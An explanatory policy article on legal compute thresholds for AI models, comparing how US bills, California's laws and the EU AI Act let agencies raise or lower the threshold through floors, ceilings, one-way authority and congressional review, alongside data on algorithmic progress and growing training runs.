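# Limits on an agency's power to change an AI compute threshold: floors and ceilings, one-way authority, and notice to Congress

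## What is a compute threshold, and who can change it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law on artificial intelligence. The law applies to an AI model, or to the company that developed it, if training the model took more computation than that. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which President Biden used in an executive order in October 2023 and California's legislature used in a bill the next year. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

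AI changes quickly and a compute threshold can go out of date, so someone needs the power to change it. A legislature can keep that power or give it to an executive branch agency, such as the US Department of Commerce. It can also let the agency move the threshold only within set limits, only in one direction, or only after Congress has had time to review the change. It is hard to give the agency enough room to keep the threshold useful without letting it weaken the law or extend it too far.

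### Counting the computation

Training a model takes a huge amount of arithmetic. A computer runs data through the model, adjusts its parameters (the numeric values that determine its output), and repeats this with more data. Most of this work consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training. It is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled.

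Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers have used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week of 604,800 seconds. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or around 10,000 for a year, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. They describe the rental price they used as optimistic, and the estimate covers only the final large run and excludes staff.

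People disagree about which computation should count toward a threshold. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a very large dataset, then improve it with further training, such as fine-tuning on data for a particular task. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recount each time. The EU counts all computation that enhances the model before deployment, including the computation used to make synthetic training data. The choice made little difference in 2024. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and the highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of was 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. Still, if a law doesn't specify what to count, there is some doubt about which models it covers.

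### Why laws use it

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow. Testing for that directly would be better in principle, but it requires a finished model, and a law may need to apply earlier (for example, to make a developer guard against theft during training). A developer can estimate training compute before starting, based on the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to, given the cost of training.

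Training compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's "loss", the amount of error in its predictions. As developers add computation, along with data and parameters, the loss falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve too, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Small versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

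Capability is even more loosely linked to harm, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but they defend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look and spare the rest. Small companies and universities mostly can't afford to cross a high threshold, and a cloud company can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. These advantages are reasons to use compute as a filter, but they don't show that any particular number is right or will stay right.

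### What a threshold triggers

Biden's order only required companies above the threshold to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a developer above 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may, however, try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

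Proposals in Congress would impose heavier duties. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. S. 2938, a Senate bill, would bar developers from deploying a covered model unless they take part in a federal testing program.

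How much freedom a legislature should give an agency to change a threshold depends partly on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers a report, setting it badly leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed report. If it triggers a bar on deployment, the same mistake can keep a harmless product off the market or allow an untested one onto it, and companies near the threshold have far more reason to lobby the agency that sets it.

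Raising a compute threshold loosens the law because fewer models exceed it, and lowering it tightens the law. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the largest models had used when Biden signed his order, falls below a threshold of 10^26. If an agency lowers the threshold by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), to 10^25, the law covers that model.

### A number only the legislature can change

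If a statute sets the threshold, only a new statute can change it. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, identifies two advantages of a statutory definition over an agency's. It has more democratic legitimacy, and it is not open to some of the legal challenges that can defeat a regulation.

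The drawback of relying on Congress to change a threshold is delay. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act split their draft into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved its share of them in July 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor. The provisions on the most powerful models were still waiting for a hearing in a separate committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the draft with Representative Lori Trahan, called it "a frustratingly slow process". Congress could probably amend one number faster, because this package was large and included a bitter dispute over state laws. But a one-line amendment would still have to compete for the same floor time, and Congress has no obligation to take it up.

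A single definition can mix fixed and adjustable numbers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million. A state agency would have set the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million, which was written into the bill.

### A number an agency can change

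Biden's Executive Order 14110 took the opposite approach and left the threshold almost entirely to the agency. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would make a model subject to reporting, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The order's own figures, 10^26 for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

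The Secretary of Commerce had to consult three other department heads and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set no minimum or maximum for the new conditions, and it required no waiting period or report to Congress for changes to them. Commerce could even have stopped using training compute as a measure, whereas the California agency under SB 1047 could have changed only the numbers.

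The arrangement was as easy to remove as to adjust, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his June 2026 order, which directs agencies to identify models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities and asks companies to take part voluntarily. If Congress had delegated the same power by statute, a president could have pressured the Secretary but could not have repealed the law alone.

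When a statute gives an agency power over a number, the agency normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking, the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) points out that the Act applies the same procedure to creating, amending and repealing a rule. So an agency that wants to move a threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 generally has to go through all of it again:

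1. The agency drafts a proposed rule. If the rule is "significant", the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks it against the president's policies and collects the views of other agencies. An economically significant rule also needs a cost-benefit analysis.
2. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register with the substance of the proposal and the legal authority for it.
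3. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days.
4. The agency reviews the comments, changes the proposal if it sees reason to, and sends a significant rule to OIRA a second time.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a "major" rule, which includes any rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year.

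A company that objects can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if, for instance, the agency acted arbitrarily or went beyond its authority.

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ widely, partly because people count different rules from different starting points. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, and 3.4 years for those that agencies finished in 2015. As Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains, that study counts from when an agency first lists the rule in its regulatory agenda, which can be well before the public sees a proposal. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a median of 13 months, though a few "instantaneous" rules pull that down. Times also vary widely between agencies, from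 just over a year for the typical rule on Medicare and Medicaid to an average of a decade for four workplace-safety rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14.

None of these rules involved a compute threshold, but a reasonable guess is that an agency could change one in about a year if nobody fought it, and in two to four years if the largest technology companies did. OIRA's review alone typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. The compute used in training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so even a one-year change would be slow by the industry's standards.

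An agency can move faster by skipping the proposal and comment period for "good cause", if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) shows that agencies do this sparingly with major rules. Outside the pandemic years, they issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal, for good cause or under some other exemption. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

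### Between the two

The case for delegation is that agencies have technical staff and can act without a vote of Congress. But voters can't remove the officials who write the rules, and those officials may depart from what Congress intended, through either capture or overreach. An agency is captured when its decisions serve a regulated firm or some other interest instead of the law's purpose. It overreaches when it extends its coverage beyond what that purpose requires.

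A fixed number avoids both, but it may become outdated and no longer pick out the models that legislators meant to reach. Delegating the power to change the number doesn't always prevent this. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary commercial machines soon caught up. The Clinton administration raised the threshold repeatedly, until the measure of speed itself stopped being useful.

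Legislators who want some delegation but not all of it have three families of limits to choose from. The sample clauses here are invented.

The first limit is a band with a lowest permitted number (the floor) and a highest (the ceiling): "The Secretary may by rule set the threshold at any number from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP." The wider the band, the more Congress trusts the agency to choose the number. If the floor and ceiling are equal, Congress sets the number itself, and if they are far enough apart, the agency is as free as Commerce was under Biden's order.

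One-way authority lets the agency move the threshold to only one side of a fixed number: "The Secretary may by rule lower the threshold below 10^26 FLOP but may not raise it above 10^26." Under this clause, a Secretary who has lowered the threshold to 10^25 may later raise it back to 10^26, so the authority is one-sided but its use is reversible. If the clause also barred raising the threshold back, it would be a ratchet, and every change would be permanent unless Congress stepped in.

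The remaining limits restrict when a new threshold takes effect, not what the number can be. A notify-and-wait clause might read: "A rule changing the threshold takes effect 90 days after the Secretary reports it to Congress." Agencies already have to send their rules to Congress, which can reject them by joint resolution, so this clause adds to an existing duty. An approval requirement is much stronger: "A rule changing the threshold takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it." A joint resolution, like a statute, needs both chambers and the president's signature. The agency can propose a new number, but the old one stays if Congress does nothing.

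## In which direction do thresholds go wrong?

Each of these limits blocks only some changes. To choose among them, a legislature has to consider which way the threshold will need to move as AI changes, and which way people will push it to serve their own interests.

Whether a threshold ends up too high or too low depends on what the law is for. Suppose a legislature picks 10^26 FLOP because it believes models above that point could help someone build a weapon. If developers later learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold has to fall to 10^25 to keep covering it. Now suppose the legislature wants regulators to study only the most advanced models (often called the "frontier"), and picks 10^26 because only a handful exceed it. As training runs grow, dozens of ordinary models will pass 10^26, and the threshold has to rise to exclude them.

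Laws don't always make clear which of these they want. Heim and Koessler think the EU's AI Act aims at the frontier, because it compares a model's capabilities with those of "the most advanced" models without specifying a date. On that reading, the EU's 10^25 threshold should go up over time. A 2025 study for the European Commission's research service, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues), still treats the aim as an open question.

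### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so reaching a given level of performance takes less computation each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, which works out to a factor of about 2.7 a year.

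It is hard to measure this because developers improve their algorithms and increase their computation at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta had used the same algorithms and data at several sizes, so the differences in capability came from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

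The weak point is k, because each family contains only four models and the three families give very different savings of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year. If k is small, extra computation explains little of the progress, and the formula counts the rest as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues doubt the highest figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

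The gains also arrive unevenly, which an average rate does not show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computation, to one change, the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which most language models now use. The size of the gains depends on scale too. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount today, progress over ten years may have been only 20-fold. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to gradually make a threshold less effective. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

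One came in late 2024, when researchers found better ways to train models, after pre-training, to reason through a problem before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure from limited data. If it is about right, one technique saved as much computation as two years of threefold annual progress.

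OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known result. According to Epoch AI, it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Erben and colleagues had said that a shift of this kind, toward improvements after pre-training that take little compute, could make compute thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of it in their data. GPT-5 looks like at least a partial example of that shift.

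Developers can also use more computation at inference, when the model is answering a question. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this can often replace some of the computation used in training, within limits, though each answer then costs more. A training threshold doesn't count the computation used at inference.

All of this suggests lowering the threshold if the law aims at a fixed danger. But how dangerous a capability is can change over time. A model that can find flaws in software is less of a threat once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. The threshold could stay where it is or even rise if society adapts quickly enough, though that may never happen if attackers benefit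 more than defenders.

Lowering a threshold to keep covering a capability as it spreads to smaller models also has a practical limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the leading models' capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year on models that run on a personal computer. A threshold low enough to cover those models would also cover many older, harmless ones. For this reason, Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, after trying other kinds of regulation.

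### Larger training runs

The growth of training runs has the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would use around 3,000 times as much as today's. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a lower figure of 1,000 times, which would still put the largest models much further above any fixed threshold.

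A regulator cares more about how many models cross the threshold than about how large the largest one is. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none above 10^26. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts its forecast by estimating the largest training run in each future year, based on how much money a developer invests, how much computation the money buys and how long the run lasts. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release that year, assumes their training compute will be distributed below the largest run roughly as in past years, and counts the models above the threshold.

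| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, the number of models grows about sixfold in three years. The counts are also likely to be low for a regulator's purposes, because they leave out models that Epoch AI doesn't consider notable and group versions built from one training run as a single model, though a law might count them separately.

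The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover too many models. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026, though their own forecast has a very wide range. They advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because the current one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator couldn't evaluate them all properly. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raise it regularly as training runs grow. Even if the agency reviewed the threshold every six months, it would have to allow for training compute doubling before the next review.

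Cheaper hardware adds to the pressure to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that it lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP but doesn't make that model any more dangerous. Raising the threshold would spare startups and universities the burden of complying and reduce the regulator's work. But it would also exempt models that are as capable as before, so society would be accepting more risk.

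Raising the threshold to follow the trend in training compute can exclude the best models, because they aren't always the ones that used the most compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold every year. The AI news site Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. An agency that had set its threshold at 10^27 based on that pattern would have left out OpenAI's best model. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, however, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

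### How far apart the two aims are

These rates are easier to compare as orders of magnitude, because thresholds are usually set at powers of ten. A threefold change is 0.48 of an order of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of 3. The table shows where a threshold of 10^26 would have to be two years later.

| What the law tries to follow | Rate of change | Orders of magnitude a year | Threshold after two years |
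|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability, slower progress | 3x less computation a year | −0.48 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| A fixed capability, faster progress | 6x less | −0.78 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| A fixed capability, best algorithms | 9x less | −0.95 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| The largest training runs | 5x more | +0.70 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

Two agencies could start from the same threshold, update it faithfully for two years and end up with thresholds more than 200 times apart, even assuming the slower rate of algorithmic progress. These rates also affect how long a band stays useful and how much harm a delay does.

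A threshold that nobody updates can fail in both directions at once, covering large models that have turned out to be harmless and missing smaller ones that have become dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, call this "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that the 10^26 threshold is already heading that way. For the first failure, she cites Epoch AI's forecast that more than 200 models will exceed the threshold by 2030. For the second, she cites distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

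No single number can fix both errors, because lowering the threshold to catch small dangerous models also covers more harmless ones, and raising it to exclude harmless models misses more dangerous ones. A legislature that relies on a compute threshold alone has to decide which error is worse. Maldonado would instead have a federal body develop a definition based on capabilities. Arnold and Bernardo would keep the compute threshold as a first filter, add capability tests, and exempt models that prove safe.

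### Who would push the threshold, and which way

Pressure to move a threshold can also be dishonest, and the most obvious kind is pressure to raise it. A company with a model just above the threshold escapes its duties if the agency raises it far enough, and the company can truthfully say that the technology has advanced.

Some of the largest companies may prefer a lower threshold. A company with models far above the threshold has to comply either way, so lowering it costs the company nothing and puts the same duties on smaller rivals, who have less money to meet them. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold that covers too many models could hold back research institutions and small developers in particular. How much an established company gains depends on the rest of the law. California's frontier model law, SB 53, applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million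 in revenue, so lowering its threshold would leave most startups free of those rules.

Companies can also influence the threshold without asking for anything, because the agency depends on them for information. Suppose a rule set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. A lab that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt every model below that. If it kept the run secret instead, the threshold would stay lower and its smaller rivals would remain covered. Erben and colleagues raise this concern about automatic thresholds and a similar one about scheduled reviews, since companies could time their disclosures and training runs around the reviews. They prefer to have a permanent expert body monitor the field continuously, but they concede that companies could try to manipulate that too.

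These predictions are based on incentives, so they deserve less weight than the growth rates, even though those are uncertain too. Erben and colleagues describe what labs could do rather than what they have done. To learn which pressure is strongest in practice, a legislature would need to look at what companies have asked for in lobbying and in comments on proposed rules. A company's public support for regulation wouldn't answer the question, because the company could want both a strict law and a high threshold.

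An agency's own interests can favor a threshold that is too low or too high. Arnold and Bernardo write that legislators usually fear an agency will apply a law about extreme risks to everyday chatbots, or increase the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. A lower threshold gives the agency more companies to oversee and a reason to ask for a larger budget. But an agency that doesn't get the budget may keep the threshold high to avoid work that Congress wanted done, because each additional model means more work for the same staff.

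A president can press for a higher or lower threshold through the department head who signs the rule and through OIRA's review. One who has promised to cut regulation will probably want it higher, and one who wants more control over AI companies will want it lower. The pressure could reverse after an election while the statute stays the same, so it is risky to design the limits around whoever is in office when the law passes.

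### Matching the limit to the problem

An agency that raises its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 may be removing ordinary models from the law, or it may be doing a favor for the companies that made them. The legislature can't read the agency's motives, but it can compare the direction the threshold ought to move with the direction in which legislators most fear the agency will be pressured to move it.

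| | The main fear is a push upward (covered companies, a president cutting regulation, an overworked agency) | The main fear is a push downward (established companies, an agency seeking wider reach) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold should fall, because the law aims at a fixed danger | One-sided authority: the agency may lower the threshold but may not raise it above the statutory number | A floor: the agency may lower the threshold, but only so far |
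| The threshold should rise, because the law aims at the leading models | A ceiling: the agency may raise the threshold, but only so far | One-sided authority: the agency may raise the threshold but may not lower it below the statutory number |

One-way authority works when the justified changes to a threshold go in one direction and the changes lawmakers fear go in the other, because the agency can then make only the justified ones. It can't make the agency act, so a company that wants a high threshold can still lobby the agency to leave it unchanged.

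When both changes go in the same direction, the agency needs permission to move the threshold that way, and the legislature can only limit how far it goes. A floor or a ceiling sets that limit in advance. A report to Congress and a waiting period could also help, by giving legislators a chance to examine the reasons for a particular change before it takes effect. If the legislature can't say which way the threshold should move, or expects pressure from both sides, it needs both a floor and a ceiling.

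## Which AI laws and bills limit how the threshold may change?

Legislators have rarely used these limits. Most US bills on advanced AI either write the compute threshold into the statute and have an agency recommend changes, or let the agency change it without a numerical limit. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, grants one-way authority by letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. None of the main federal bills sets a floor and a ceiling, and neither does California's law or the EU's.

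### Advice to the legislature

An agency has the least power over a threshold when it can only recommend a change. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review advanced models before their release. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, could be used by people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress "recommended changes, if any" to that definition, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that models could pose.

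The more natural reading is that 10^26 would have stayed until Congress passed a new statute, because nothing in the paragraph on the Secretary's recommendation puts it into effect. The drafting is a little confusing, though. The definition opens with an exception for that later paragraph, which is headed "Alternate definition", as if the Secretary's version could replace the original. The bill expired with that Congress about two weeks after its introduction.

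California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and works in much the same way, but on a faster schedule. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The legislature can accept or ignore the recommendations.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, follows the same plan. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft takes many of its safety provisions from existing state laws. The draft sets the threshold at 10^26, counting the original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. By January 1, 2028, and every year after, the director of the Center for AI Standards and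 Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would send Congress recommendations for updating the definitions. The director would first have to consult companies, universities, public bodies and open-source developers, and consider whether a company could tell if the law applied to it.

Unlike the other two, the draft would have its main duties for developers expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, it would have received two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, before the duties ended in late 2029.

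An expiry date gives Congress a reason to reconsider the threshold, which a report alone does not. But Congress could renew the law without changing the number, and if it failed to act, the duties would end for all models, including those everyone agreed were dangerous. Three years is also a long time to wait, because a threshold that followed the largest training runs would have to rise about 25-fold in the first two.

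Under all three measures, a company that captured the agency would gain only a favorable report, and would still have to persuade a legislature to change the threshold. So would an agency that wanted to extend its own reach.

### A rule that waits for approval

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets an initial compute threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. The new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval after receiving the rule.

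The clause lets the Secretary propose changes to any part of the definition. A proposal could replace training compute with a test of capabilities, and it could cover more models or fewer. The clause sets no criteria, floor or ceiling for these proposals. Congress would have to pass a law to put any change into effect, as it would after a recommendation, but it would have a finished rule to vote on.

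The Secretary would need a joint resolution to rewrite the definition, which could make unclear wording hard to fix. The original wording may prove unclear because the bill covers a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations without specifying whether later fine-tuning counts. The bill also defines computing power to include the resources used to deploy and run a model, which are separate from training.

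The limits are strict because the threshold determines which developers must join the testing program before they deploy a model, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Lowering the threshold could therefore stop a company from selling a product already on the market.

The bill sets no deadline for Congress to vote and no schedule for the Secretary to review the definition. But it requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and to update it every year. The plan must propose ways to keep the rules relevant as algorithms become more efficient, so Congress would learn of an outdated threshold even if the Secretary never proposed a new one. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

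### California's cost test

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have let an agency change its compute threshold but left changes to its $100 million cost test to the legislature. Under the final text, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the threshold would have been 10^26 until January 1, 2027, when California's Government Operations Agency would have chosen a new one. If the agency missed that date, 10^26 would have stayed in force until it acted.

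The bill treated fine-tuned models the same way. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, the agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold.

A model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, so the cost test could only narrow the law's coverage. A model that used 10^27 operations but cost $60 million would have been exempt, and so would one that cost $200 million but used fewer operations than the threshold.

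The effect of the cost test depends on the price of computation. Let P be the price of 10^26 operations, in millions of dollars. Then $100 million buys (100 / P) × 10^26 operations, and the law can't cover a model that used fewer operations than that, whatever threshold the agency sets.

| Price of 10^26 FLOP | Computation that $100 million buys |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| $100 million | 10^26 |
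| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 10^27 |

Suppose the price of 10^26 operations falls to $50 million, and the agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because researchers have found that smaller models are dangerous. The change has no effect, because a model trained with 10^25 operations costs $5 million and one trained with 10^26 costs $50 million, so both stay exempt. If the agency instead raises the threshold to 10^27, the law no longer covers any model between 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations.

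The agency could formally raise or lower the compute threshold, but as computation became cheaper, it could in practice only have loosened the law. The cost test would also have loosened the law every time prices fell, without any decision by the agency.

When California's legislature passed the bill, this was still some way off. *Legal Considerations* estimates that training a model with more than 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at the time, so the cost test excluded nothing at first. (Heim and Koessler's lower figure, $70 million, assumed an optimistic rental price.)

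An earlier version of SB 1047 had the opposite bias. The text that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered smaller models without any agency changing a number. It would have been harder to apply, because a developer would have had to predict its model's scores and compare them with those of models from 2024. The Assembly replaced the second test with the cost test after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation.

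### The EU's right of objection

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold itself, through a "delegated act", a type of regulation that the EU's legislators authorize the Commission to make. *Legal Considerations* lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, which is usually a reason to raise it. The Commission can therefore move the threshold in either direction, and the Act sets no minimum or maximum.

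Under Article 97, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either of them can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect, whereas a change under S. 2938 fails if Congress does not act.

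The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it earlier, for example if the Commission uses it badly, without the EU having to amend the rest of the Act.

The threshold was still at its original level in 2025, when Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise it tenfold.

An outdated threshold would do less damage in the EU than under most of the American bills, because the Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if a model's capabilities or impact match those of the models the Act is meant to cover. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and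 a dangerous model then appeared at 3 × 10^25, the Commission could still designate that model without lowering the threshold. But it would have to justify each designation separately, which would take more work than applying a threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only power

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions of their June draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The June draft left the threshold to Congress. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, "may by regulation increase" the threshold but has no power to decrease it.

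The starting point is again 10^26. The bill then divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Test, in addition to having trained or begun training a model above 10^26 | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish a safety plan; hire an auditor every year |
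| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Have a licensed outside organization assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

The Under Secretary may raise the dollar amounts as well as the compute threshold. Raising a dollar amount moves some companies down a tier, but raising the compute threshold has a greater effect because every tier depends on it. These provisions would not apply to a company with $20 billion in revenue if none of its models exceeded the new threshold.

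A higher compute threshold would also narrow an emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model by its training compute, so the Secretary could not issue such an order for a model below the threshold, even with good evidence that it was dangerous.

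The bill requires each threshold to be at the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the rest. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. In applying this test, the Under Secretary must take into account better algorithms, more efficient hardware, training costs, inflation and the effect of a change on the companies involved.

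These criteria don't fit well with a power only to raise the threshold. The bill targets a fixed level of danger, so its threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The Under Secretary must consider those improvements but can't lower the threshold in response.

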